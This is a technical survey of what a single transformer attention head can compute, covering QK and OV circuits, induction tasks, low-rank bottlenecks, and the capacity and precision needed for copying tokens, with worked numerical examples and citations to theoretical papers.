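# What a Single Attention Head Can Compute: Limits on Copying and Induction

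## What an attention head computes and how its limits are measured

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. At each position in a text, a head computes a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that position. The rest of a standard transformer processes each position separately, so anything the model takes from earlier in the text, such as a name or the format of a list, has to come through its heads. A large model has thousands of heads, and researchers have asked which copying tasks a single head can perform, which need several heads in the same layer, and which need a second layer. Their theorems can seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions.

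### From text to vectors and back

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An embedding table turns each token into a list of m numbers, called its embedding vector, where m is the width of the model. The table gives "dog" the same vector wherever it appears, so the model also needs position information. The simplest scheme, used in the definitions of *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token's vector. Other schemes, such as rotary encodings, make the comparison between two tokens depend on the distance between them.

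The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer normally consists of a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. After the last layer, an output map called the unembedding turns the vector at a position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The larger a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the next token.

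Much of the theory uses a simplified transformer, the one-layer attention-only model, which has token and position embeddings, one layer of heads and an output map, but no feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic studied small attention-only models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), partly because they had much less success understanding feed-forward layers.

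### One head, step by step

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the vectors at the n positions, and take the last position as the query position, the one where the head's output matters. The head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O, whose entries come from training. It multiplies xₙ by Q to get a query vector and multiplies every xⱼ by K to get a key vector. The attention score of token j is the dot product of the two:

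sⱼ = (Q xₙ) · (K xⱼ)

Implementations usually divide this by a constant, which Q can absorb. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Finally the head averages the value vectors V xⱼ with these weights and multiplies the result by O:

output = O (a₁ V x₁ + … + aₙ V xₙ)

Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the value vectors were the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, the weighted average would be about 8.4, so a head meant to copy the 10 would output a blend of the values. Raising the first score from 2 to 10 brings the average to 9.999, but no finite score gives the other tokens zero weight.

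Longer sequences make this worse. If there are 999 other tokens with score 0 instead of two, a first token with a score of 2 gets less than 1% of the weight. It would need a score of about 8.2 to get back to a weight of 0.79. In general, the score needed to maintain a given weight grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so it rises slowly but without limit.

A layer usually has several heads, each with its own four matrices, and adds up their outputs. Textbooks usually describe this as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues showed gives the same sum. Heads in the same layer work in parallel on the same input, so a head can only use the outputs of heads in earlier layers.

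### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices matter only in pairs. The score equals xₙᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ, so Q and K enter only through their product, the QK circuit. Likewise, token j contributes aⱼ (OV) xⱼ to the output, so V and O enter only through the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines how much weight each token gets, and the OV circuit determines what a token contributes once it has that weight. This reading goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who justify it with a thought experiment. If we run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, provided we ignore the rescaling step called layer normalisation, as they do.

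In a one-layer model, one can also multiply the embedding and unembedding into the two circuits. Each circuit then becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. The QK table holds the attention score from each current token to each earlier token, and the OV table holds how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. A copying head is one whose OV circuit raises the output probability of the token it attends to. Together, the tables yield rules that researchers call skip trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token jointly change the odds of a third token coming next.

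A head cannot produce every possible version of these tables, because Q, K and V each map a vector of m numbers to a much shorter one, whose length is the head dimension. Elhage and colleagues give 64 and 128 as common head dimensions, in models whose width can reach tens of thousands. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and neither circuit's rank can exceed the head dimension.

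### The tasks

The simplest task is to copy the previous token. In the sequence "red green blue", for example, the correct output at "blue" is "green". A previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the query position, and it needs only position information to find that token.

The induction task is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. In the pattern [A][B] … [A] the answer is B, so a text that mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" should continue with "Lovelace". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) adds a special "no answer" symbol for tokens that have not occurred before. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) also calls the task associative recall. The task is harder than it looks because the head has to find B by the token before it, and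 B's own embedding contains no information about that token. The term "induction head" refers to a particular solution, in which a head in the second layer or later performs the task using information from an earlier head.

In k-hop induction, the lookup runs k times, each time starting from the letter the previous lookup found. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), an earlier paper by the same three authors, defines this version and gives the example "baebcabebdea". The last letter is a, and the latest earlier a is followed by b, so the 1-hop answer is b. The latest b before that one is followed by c, so the 2-hop answer is c. That c has no earlier occurrence, so the 3-hop answer is the "no answer" symbol.

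*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that repeated induction tends to copy a whole string token by token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat on the mat". This works as long as each lookup has one sensible result. If the model treated "The" and "the" as the same token, then after it produced "sat on the", the next lookup would match the start of the second sentence and return "cat" instead of "mat".

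Another task, endpoint selection, comes from the theory of head counts. The input holds two tokens and a third that determines which of them the model must output. Given 7, 4 and an instruction meaning "second", the answer is 4. The model outputs the answer at a query token, a placeholder that is the same for every input.

### What "can represent" means

A model can represent a task if some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every input. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) use this standard in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*. A model that fails on one string in a million does not compute the function by this standard. An impossibility proof therefore does not rule out a head that is right nearly all the time, unless the proof also bounds the error rate.

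Learnability is the separate question of whether training would find the right weights. If no suitable weights exist, training cannot produce them, but even when a proof shows that they exist, training may never reach them. Sanford and colleagues found that transformers with enough layers did learn k-hop induction when trained on it, but they leave a theoretical explanation of that learning as an open problem.

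### What a proof counts and what it leaves free

The number of heads is the most obvious resource to count, but some papers leave it out. Yang and colleagues omit multi-head attention from their definitions because single-head attention can emulate it. This can only be true when the model can use another resource, such as extra layers. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every additional head in a single attention-only layer makes new functions computable.

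Width and precision (the number of bits, p, in which the model stores each number) are the other two measures of size. Whether a proof has to limit them depends largely on the readout, the step from the layer's output to an answer. A linear readout computes several linear functions of the output and picks the largest, much as a language model picks the token with the largest logit. An arbitrary readout may apply any function. For example, if a head weights the digits 3, 1, 4 equally, and the value of a digit at position j is the digit divided by 10ʲ, the head's output is (0.3 + 0.01 + 0.004) / 3. An arbitrary readout can multiply this by 3, recover the whole string from 0.314, and then compute whatever the task requires, so the head only has to pack the digits into one number. This takes about one more decimal digit of precision per token, so a proof that allows an arbitrary readout must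 limit precision. It must also limit width because, as Sanford and colleagues note, a vector with as many entries as the text has tokens can hold the entire input.

Position information can be additive, with one vector for the token plus one for the position, or joint, where each combination of the two can have its own unrelated vector. Joint embeddings are more general than anything in common use and include additive ones as a special case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove their lower bounds for joint embeddings, so the bounds also apply to additive ones. They build their examples with additive embeddings, which joint embeddings also allow.

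The query vector depends on the token at the query position. If that token is always the same placeholder, every other token's score depends only on that other token and its position. In ordinary induction, the query token is the current word, so the scores also depend on that word.

Two recent models of a single layer show how differently these choices can fall.

| | Rajaraman and colleagues | Sanford and colleagues, one-layer proof |
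|---|---|---|
| Heads | counted exactly | counted as part of total size |
| Width and precision | unlimited | counted as part of total size |
| Position information | joint, for impossibility proofs | any function of token and position |
| Where the answer appears | at one fixed query token | at every position |
| Readout | linear | arbitrary |

Neither set of impossibility results implies the other. In the first, models with too few heads fail at any width and precision, but a more powerful readout might let them succeed. The second holds for any readout, but applies only to models that are small in heads, width and precision taken together.

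Proofs also differ in whether one set of weights must work for texts of every length. Both models in the table fix the length in advance. Yang and colleagues allow position embeddings and precision to vary with length but think proofs should state how much they vary, because without any restriction a construction could have built-in answers to problems that no program can solve.

### Why universal approximation does not settle the question

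A universal approximation theorem shows that large enough networks of a given kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Several such theorems exist for transformers, and they seem at first to rule out limits on heads.

The original universal approximation theorem for transformers, from *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019), needs only two heads per layer, each with a head dimension of 1, but it can require an enormous number of layers. The proof divides the input space into small cubes of side δ, and for n tokens of width d the number of layers grows like n(1/δ)ᵈⁿ. Ten tokens of width 1 with δ = 0.1 require on the order of a hundred billion layers. The attention layers give each input a distinctive code, and the feed-forward layers map each code to a stored answer, so the network is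 in effect a giant lookup table. The theorem also measures error as an average over inputs, so the network can still make large errors on a small set of them. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) needs only one layer and a feed-forward network, but it requires "sufficiently many" heads and dimensions without giving a number.

The universal approximation result in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict most directly with limits on a single head. Liu and colleagues use one layer and one head, with no feed-forward network, and bound the error on every input. But they place a linear layer before the head that mixes positions, so the vectors the head attends over represent small cubes of the input space instead of tokens. The scores pick out the cube nearest to the actual input,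 and the value vector for that cube holds the answer. Ten tokens of width 1, with ten divisions each, require ten billion cubes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that long sequences inflate the number of parameters. In *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use two attention layers, or one followed by an extra softmax, and also rely on linear maps across positions.

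A head in the first layer of a language model takes one vector per token as input, and each vector depends only on that token and its position.

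## Choosing where to look: how head size limits the attention pattern

To copy a particular token, a head has to give it a higher score than the others. It computes the scores from queries and keys, which are much shorter than the token vectors. This compression makes some attention patterns impossible, though heads still seem able to produce the ones that matter most for text.

### The rank of the score matrix

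Each position in a text has its own query and key, so the scores for n tokens form an n-by-n score matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Each entry is the dot product of one query and one key. If the head dimension is r, every row is a weighted sum of the same r vectors, each of which lists one coordinate of all n keys. The rank of the score matrix is therefore at most r, as is the rank of the QK circuit.

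The restriction is easiest to see when r is 1. Queries and keys are then single numbers, and a score is their product. Suppose three tokens have the keys 1, 2 and 3. A positive query gives the third token the highest score, a negative query gives it to the first, and no query gives it to the second.

A head with two dimensions can in principle pick out any single token. If the keys lie evenly spaced around a circle, a query that points at one of them gives that token the highest score. However, with 1,000 tokens, neighbouring keys point in almost the same direction, and the head needs scores of about 100,000 to put 79% of its weight on the right token. It also cannot divide its weight between two tokens on opposite sides of the circle without including others.

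### Arbitrary patterns need a dimension for almost every token

The term "low-rank bottleneck" comes from Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. They asked when a head can produce any attention pattern on a given text. Their theorem assumes that the head dimension equals the width. If this dimension is at least n, the number of tokens, and no token's vector is a weighted sum of the others, then for any table of positive weights, some choice of Q and K produces it exactly. The proof sets each score to the logarithm of the desired weight, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Q and K can produce these scores because the token vectors are independent, so every token can be given any query and key.

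If the dimension is smaller than n, there is at least one text on which the head cannot produce some pattern. The proof uses one dimension and two tokens, whose vectors are the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever Q is, so it attends equally to both tokens and cannot split its weight 75 to 25. This proves the theorem, but the head fails because the second token's vector is zero. A score matrix of rank 1 could hold the scores log 3 and 0, which would give the right split. *Nexus* (2025) makes the more general point that standard attention can fail even on patterns whose logarithms form a matrix of rank 1.

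One version of the limit follows from the softmax and does not depend on awkward token vectors. Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores leaves its weights unchanged. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) observes that the scores therefore matter only after centring, which removes one dimension. A head dimension of n − 1 is enough for any pattern if the token vectors are independent. With a smaller head dimension, some patterns are impossible whatever the token vectors are. In a language model, tokens attend only backwards, but the second half of a text can attend freely to the first half, so the required head dimension still grows in proportion to n.

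Today's models could not work if text required arbitrary attention patterns, because their head dimension is far below the length of the texts they read. Among the well-known transformers listed in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025), the width grew from 512 to as much as 18,432 between 2017 and 2024, while the head dimension stayed between 64 and 256. Amsel and colleagues also point out that the theorem is about patterns on one input, so it implies nothing about which functions a layer of small heads can compute.

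### Sparse patterns need far fewer

Heads often put nearly all their attention weight on a few tokens. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved that the head dimension needed for such sparse patterns grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Their theorem covers patterns in which each query attends to at most k tokens and each token receives attention from at most k queries. The head only has to approximate the pattern, which means that each unwanted token must get less than a fraction ε of the weight of any wanted one, and the ratios between the wanted tokens' weights must be roughly right.

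The construction gives every token a random key. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so a key's dot product with any other key is small compared with its dot product with itself. The query is a scaled-up sum of the keys of the tokens it should attend to, so it gets a high score with each of those keys and only a little random noise from the rest. The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the dimension needed grows logarithmically with the number of keys.

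This is compatible with the bottleneck theorem because Bhojanapalli and colleagues require every weight to be exact, including the tiny ones, and a small change to a matrix can greatly reduce its rank. Suppose every token should attend to itself. The obvious score matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, and its rank is n. If the zeros can be replaced by any numbers between −1 and 1, a matrix of much lower rank is enough, and its diagonal scores are still much larger than the rest.

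The two theorems also differ in that Bhojanapalli and colleagues fit Q and K to fixed token vectors, whereas Likhosherstov and colleagues fix Q and K and fit the token vectors to the pattern. In the first layer, the token vectors can't be adjusted to suit each pattern, because they depend only on tokens and positions. In later layers, they can be adjusted only as far as earlier layers can produce the right vectors.

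The logarithmic bound also has large constants. For 512 tokens with one target each and ε = 0.15, the formula of Likhosherstov and colleagues gives a dimension of about 3,400, which is more than the number of tokens. In practice their algorithm worked with 300, and in simulations with 512 to 3,072 tokens the dimension it needed followed a logarithmic curve in all twelve settings they tried. But an ε of 0.15 allows each of the 511 unwanted tokens to have nearly 15% of the target's weight, and together they could then outweigh it by about 77 to 1. To guarantee that most of the weight stays on the target, ε has to shrink like 1/n. The bound then grows with the cube of log n, which for long texts is still much slower than n. The bound also grows with the square of k, so patterns that spread attention over many tokens lose this advantage.

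Trained heads seem to use few dimensions. According to *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), a few directions dominate the queries and keys in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B. *OpenAttention* (2026) describes a shortcut that projects queries and keys onto 32 dimensions and uses the rough scores to select a sixteenth of the context. The selection contained 97% of the 32 tokens with the highest true scores. These results describe what heads learned at their present size, and larger heads might have learned to use more dimensions.

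### A task that needs a full-size head

Amsel and colleagues found a simple function for which small heads are a poor substitute for a large one. Given a set of candidate points on the unit sphere in m dimensions and a query point y, the function returns the candidate nearest to y. For unit vectors, the squared distance between a candidate x and y is 2 − 2x·y, so the nearest candidate has the largest dot product with y. A single head with dimension m can compute this function. Its QK circuit is the identity matrix multiplied by a large constant c, so each candidate's score is c(x·y). Its OV circuit is the identity, which copies the chosen point. As c grows, the output approaches the nearest candidate, and the same circuits work for any number of candidates.

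A head with a smaller dimension r receives only r numbers about each candidate. The lower bound of Amsel and colleagues is generous to such heads in every other respect. They may turn those r numbers and y into attention weights by any function at all, at unlimited precision and with an OV circuit of any rank, and they face only two candidates, at right angles to each other. Even so, getting the mean squared error below a constant divided by m + 1 takes more than

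C · 2^(m − (r+1) log₂(2m/r))

heads, where C is another constant. For a width of 8,192 and a head dimension of 128, as in the largest version of Meta's original LLaMA model, the exponent is 7,289. If the permitted error stays fixed while m grows, the number of heads must grow at least like a power of m/r, and the power rises as the permitted error falls. A more complicated function, built from about 2m² nearest-neighbour searches, requires exponentially many small heads (or exponentially large OV weights) even at a constant error.

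The proof uses the symmetry of the task. With two candidates, the answer depends only on the sign of (x₁ − x₂)·y, so no direction matters more than any other. But each head is limited to r particular directions. Amsel and colleagues split the target into components of increasing frequency on the sphere, like a Fourier series, and show that one head can capture only a small share of each.

Adding the outputs of many weak heads does not solve the problem. A head of dimension 1 can pick the right one of two candidates slightly more than half the time, with an edge on the order of 1/√m. A majority vote among enough such heads would almost always be right, but an attention layer adds their outputs and returns a blend of the two candidates. A second layer can take the vote. Amsel and colleagues prove that, for two candidates, on the order of m³/ε² one-dimensional heads are then enough, where ε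 is now the permitted squared error, provided each candidate carries an extra position label. They conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with r < m, however deep, can approximate the function for every number of candidates.

The lower bound measures how far the layer's output vector is from the right point. But with two perpendicular candidates, picking the largest logit amounts to taking the vote, so the bound does not show that a model with many small heads would choose the wrong token.

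It also gives no useful limit when r reaches half of m, since the exponent is then negative. Experiments suggest that the difficulty continues beyond that point. Amsel and colleagues trained standard transformers, including feed-forward networks, to find the farthest of 16 random points in 64 dimensions. With one layer, heads of dimension 64 learned the task accurately and heads of dimension 32 failed, even when the model had many more of them. More layers helped, but the best low-rank model, with five layers, did no better than the worst model with full-size heads. In the one-layer models that succeeded, the QK circuit was very nearly a large negative multiple of the identity, which matches the construction for farthest-point search.

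In-context regression shows the same dependence on head size. Each prompt contains pairs of a vector x and a number w·x. The vector w is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt, and the model must predict w·x for a new x. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, trained six-layer transformers with eight heads on this task. The models failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of x.

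Kuang and colleagues then replaced the product of Q and K with structured matrices, which can have full rank without a separate parameter for every entry. One kind needs on the order of m^1.5 parameters instead of m². With it, an eight-head model learned the regression task at a width of 256. A standard model needed a single head and a width of 512 to learn the task, and failed with eight heads even at that width. The structured model succeeded without using fewer heads, which supports the view that rank was the obstacle.

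### Recognising the same token

Induction relies on this kind of similarity score to compare the current token with the predecessor of each earlier token. Once an earlier layer has added a record of each token's predecessor to that token's vector, the head makes the same comparison as the nearest-neighbour head, scoring matches high and everything else lower.

A small head can identify exact token matches because the vocabulary is finite. Each of 50,000 tokens can have its own string of 16 entries, each +1 or −1, since there are 65,536 such strings. The dot product of a string with itself is 16, and with any other string it is at most 14. A head dimension of 16 is therefore enough to give exact matches the highest score, and scaling up Q or K makes the gap as large as the softmax requires. The embeddings only have to reserve 16 coordinates for these strings.

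The nearest-neighbour bound does not contradict this, because its proof assumes points spread evenly in all directions. Amsel and colleagues list as an open question how their method applies to text, which is discrete. A head that has to find the word closest in meaning, rather than the same word, may face a problem closer to theirs.

### Storing many relations between tokens

"Same token" is a single rule for the whole vocabulary. A QK circuit can also store relations that follow no rule, such as which capital belongs to which country. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many such relations fit into one layer. Given v tokens and e relations, each linking one token to another, the layer has to identify the related pairs in any selection of tokens. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension D, the number of heads times the head dimension.

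A counting argument gives a lower bound. The query and key matrices of all the heads together contain 2mD numbers. If each stores a fixed number of bits, they must hold enough bits to distinguish every possible list of e relations, which requires D to be at least of the order of

(e/m) · log(v²/e)

Storing twice as many relations therefore takes roughly twice the total key dimension, and doubling the width roughly halves the key dimension needed. Adler proves the same bound without a limit on precision, as long as a fixed margin separates the scores of related and unrelated pairs and the weights stay within a fixed scale.

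The best way to divide D among heads depends on how crowded the embeddings are. If the width is as large as the vocabulary, each token can have its own coordinate. When every token also has exactly one partner, one head with a dimension of order log v is enough. Each token's key is a random string of +1s and −1s, and its query is its partner's key.

Real vocabularies have more tokens (v) than the model's width (m), so the embeddings overlap. When a head converts a token into its string, it also picks up fragments of other tokens' strings, and this noise grows with the number of tokens the head handles. In Adler's construction, a head that handles B tokens needs a dimension on the order of (B/m)² log v, so one head for the entire vocabulary needs (v/m)² log v. If the vocabulary is split among v/m heads with m tokens each, every head needs only about log v, and the total is (v/m) log v. When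 v is ten times m, the split reduces the total roughly tenfold, ignoring constants.

These figures assume that a pair counts as related if any head gives it a high score. With ordinary softmax, the advantage is smaller by a factor of log v. The comparison also holds only for heads built this way, and Adler notes that it does not rule out a better design for a single head.

Adler tested the idea on a one-layer transformer with fixed embeddings from GPT-2, using 6,144 common tokens and a width of 768. The model had to learn a partner for each token, find that partner among 16 pairs in the prompt, and output the other member of the pair. Each pair occupied a single position, so the model never needed to attend to two positions at once. Models with several heads came close to perfect accuracy at a total key dimension of 512. With one head and a key dimension of 256 or more, some training runs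 ended with accuracy near zero and the others stalled at about 81%. The runs near zero look like failures of training, so the experiment is better evidence about what a single head learns than about what it can represent. At a total key dimension of 64, splitting it into eight heads of dimension 8 was counterproductive because the heads were too small.

### Many small heads or one large one

Stored relations favour several small heads, while nearest-neighbour search favours one large head, because each head applies its own softmax before the layer adds the outputs. If the layer added the heads' scores first, several small heads would be equivalent to one large one. Separate softmaxes help with stored relations because each head handles its own share of the tokens, and noise from one share does not enter the scores of another. In a nearest-neighbour search, every coordinate contributes to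 every comparison. A head with half of the coordinates computes only half of the dot product, and its softmax sets the attention weights from that half before the layer combines the heads.

Many small heads work better when the layer must store many unrelated pairs in crowded embeddings, while one large head works better when the layer must compare vectors that vary in many directions at once. Designers usually set the number of heads to the width divided by the head dimension, so they have to choose between the two.

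In language tasks, small heads appear to reduce performance only slightly. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained versions of BERT-large, a Google language model with a width of 1,024, at a constant number of parameters. Going from 8 heads of dimension 128 to 32 heads of dimension 32 lowered the score on a question-answering test from 90.9 to 90.5. Most of the training texts were 128 tokens long, so the decline began where their theorem predicts. When they instead kept the head dimension at 128 and the width at 512, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the score from 89.6 to 91.0, though it also nearly doubled the number of parameters.

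Kuang and colleagues say that language modelling does not seem to suffer from the bottleneck, and one of their experiments is consistent with this. They compared nearby tokens using up to 64 dimensions, but tokens in different halves of the text using only 32. In small character-level models, this had a lower loss than standard attention for the same amount of computation.

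## Copying a token's identity: how few dimensions are enough

Suppose the QK circuit has already put all of the head's attention on the right token. The OV circuit then has to pass on which token it was using only r numbers, where r is the head dimension, though the vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens. In exact arithmetic, two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size. Useful copying needs more dimensions, because computers round numbers and because a token whose logit is only slightly larger than the others gets only slightly more probability.

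### The token-to-token table

Let eₜ be the embedding of token t, and uₛ the vector that the unembedding uses to compute the logit of token s. A head that attends only to t adds this amount to the logit of s:

T(t, s) = uₛ · (O V eₜ)

These numbers fill row t of the OV table. The value vector aₜ = V eₜ has r entries. O and the unembedding give each token s a readout vector bₛ = Oᵀuₛ, also with r entries. The table's entry in row t and column s is the dot product aₜ · bₛ, so the table's rank is at most r.

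The head copies every token correctly if each token's own logit is the largest in its row:

T(t, t) > T(t, s) for every s ≠ t

The margin is the gap between a token's own logit and the next largest. This condition is stricter than the definition of a copying head, which only requires the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a trained head that nearly meets the condition. The head is in a one-layer model that outputs the largest of several numbers by attending mostly to large numbers and copying them. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for every number above about 7. Smaller numbers are rarely the right answer, which may be why training did not fix their rows.

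### One dimension and two

If r is 1, value vectors and readout vectors are single numbers, so each row of the table is the same list of readout numbers multiplied by aₜ. The token with the largest readout number gets the largest logit when aₜ is positive, and the token with the smallest gets it when aₜ is negative. The head can therefore output only two different tokens, however large the vocabulary is. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) states this limit for any table of rank one.

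Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) study the output layers of language and translation models in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Without a bias, a token can never have the largest logit if its output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. The same holds for a head's readout vectors. On a line, the hull of all the vectors is a segment, so only the two tokens at its ends can have the largest logit. In a plane, the hull is a polygon, which can have any number of corners, so there is no limit on how many tokens can.

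The simplest such polygon places n tokens at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 and uses the same point as a token's value vector and readout vector. Each table entry is then the cosine of the angle between two tokens. A token's own logit is 1, and its neighbours' logits are cos(2π/n), so the margin is

1 − cos(2π/n) ≈ 2π²/n²

The margin is positive for every n, so a head of dimension two can copy a vocabulary of any size. For 50,000 tokens, however, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

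A bias, meaning a constant that the model adds to each logit whatever token the head attends to, saves one more dimension. Number the tokens, let token t have the value t and the readout number t, and give output s the bias −s²/2. Its logit is then

ts − s²/2 = t²/2 − (t − s)²/2

which is largest when s = t. One dimension is now enough for any number of tokens. A one-layer model can produce this bias without a special parameter when the query token is always the same, because the model adds the query token's own vector to the head's output. But the margin is only 1/2, while the logits for 50,000 tokens exceed a billion, so this method needs even more precision than the circle.

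### What a tiny margin costs

In the standard 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With 50,000 tokens on the circle, a computer would round a token's own logit and those of its two neighbours to the same value. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not help, because the rounding errors grow in proportion. Telling the tokens apart takes about 27 bits of precision, and each doubling of the vocabulary adds two more. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the gap between a token's logit and its neighbours' falls below the spacing between numbers once the circle holds more than about 70 tokens.

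Even with perfect precision, the softmax would spread probability over neighbouring tokens, as attention does when keys lie on a circle. If we scale the logits so that a token's own logit is 15, the token gets a probability of about 0.02%. Raising this to 50% would require a logit of about 100 million.

More dimensions help because, as with keys, they have room for many nearly perpendicular vectors. Suppose each token's value vector and readout vector are the same random string of r entries, each +1/√r or −1/√r. A token's own logit is again 1, but two different strings agree in about half of their places, so most other logits are close to 0. With 64 entries, the closest pair among 50,000 random strings will usually differ in at least 8 places, which leaves a margin of at least 0.25. With 128 entries, the closest pair usually differs in at least 28 places.

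The table compares these codes for 50,000 tokens. The margins assume that a token's own logit is 1, and the probabilities assume that the model scales it up to 15.

| Head dimension | Code | Smallest margin | Typical probability of the copied token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | points on a circle | 0.000000008 | 0.02% |
| 16 | distinct strings | 0.125 | 13% |
| 64 | random strings | about 0.25 | 92% |
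| 128 | random strings | about 0.44 | 96% |

The 16-entry strings that let a head recognise exact matches also rank the right token first. But many other strings differ from the right one in only a few places, and together they get most of the probability. Going from 64 to 128 dimensions adds little, because even perfectly perpendicular vectors would give the right token only 98.5% of the probability at this scale.

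Tokens that can never rank first are also rare when there are this many dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expect none among 10,000 tokens with random output vectors once there are more than about 30 dimensions. They found such tokens in 13 of 150 trained models, and all 13 were translation models. Most of these tokens were rare fragments or noise.

### When the embedding and the unembedding do not match

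The calculation so far assumes that each token's code can be chosen freely and that the head's input and output use the same code. Some models come close to this because they use the same vectors for the embedding and the unembedding. The OV circuit can then project every vector onto the same r directions. If the vectors are roughly random, the projections behave like the random strings above, so this one projection copies the whole vocabulary.

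If the tokens' embeddings and unembeddings are unrelated, the OV circuit has to store a separate link from each token's embedding to its unembedding. Copying is then as hard as learning any other one-to-one table, such as a code that replaces every word with another. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a matrix of rank r in a model of width m can store a number of links proportional to r × m, up to logarithmic factors. The result depends on random embeddings that overlap slightly. With exactly perpendicular embeddings, the limit would be m tokens, because m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular vectors. When Nichani and colleagues trained full-rank matrices to copy tokens, the number of tokens the matrices could copy with 99% accuracy grew almost in proportion to m².

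In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the exact limit for full-rank matrices and independent random vectors. For a large vocabulary of n tokens, some matrix gives every correct token the highest logit if m² is more than 2n log n, and no matrix does if m² is less. They explain the logarithm with a rough calculation. If the correct token's logit is about 1, interference from the other stored links gives each wrong token a random logit of typical size √n/m. The largest of n such logits is about √(2 log n) times that size, and it must stay below 1 for the correct token to rank first.

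For 50,000 tokens, this formula gives a minimum width of about 1,040, though a correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture for finite vocabularies lowers it to about 850. So even a full-rank head probably could not copy the whole vocabulary in a model of width 768 with unrelated embeddings. Smaller heads need wider models, because capacity falls with rank. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) measures capacity by n log n / m², where n is the number of tokens and m is the width, and calculates it as 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank. At quarter rank, 50,000 tokens would need a width of about 1,320 and a head dimension of about 330. The paper proves that lower-rank matrices can reach these capacities, but whether they can exceed them is an open question.

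The best matrices achieve this by keeping the margins small. The simplest way to store links is to add up one rank-one matrix per link, which makes the correct logits high on average but lets them vary widely. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the optimal matrix raises each correct logit just above the highest logit that any wrong token is likely to reach. A head that uses its full capacity therefore picks the right token but gives it only a little more probability than the runner-up.

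In trained models, the embeddings and unembeddings are related but not identical, so a head of dimension 64 may copy much of the vocabulary well and the rest poorly.

### Measuring copying with eigenvalues

Checking every row of such a large table is slow, so Elhage and colleagues proposed a shortcut based on eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens that the table only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the tokens in the combination tends to raise the logits of those same tokens. The combination may be narrow, such as different capitalisations of one word, or as broad as all plural nouns. The table has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, which can be computed from an r-by-r matrix.

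A common copying score is the sum of the real parts of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes. It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and close to 0 for a random table. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were clearly copying, based on their eigenvalues, and reached the same conclusion by inspecting the tables.

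The eigenvalues have the same sum as the table's diagonal entries, so a high score means that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues warn that some tokens can still lower theirs. For example, suppose there are two tokens, A and B. Attending to A gives A and B the logits 4 and −3, and attending to B gives them 2 and −1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1, the maximum, but attending to B lowers B's own logit and makes A the more likely output.

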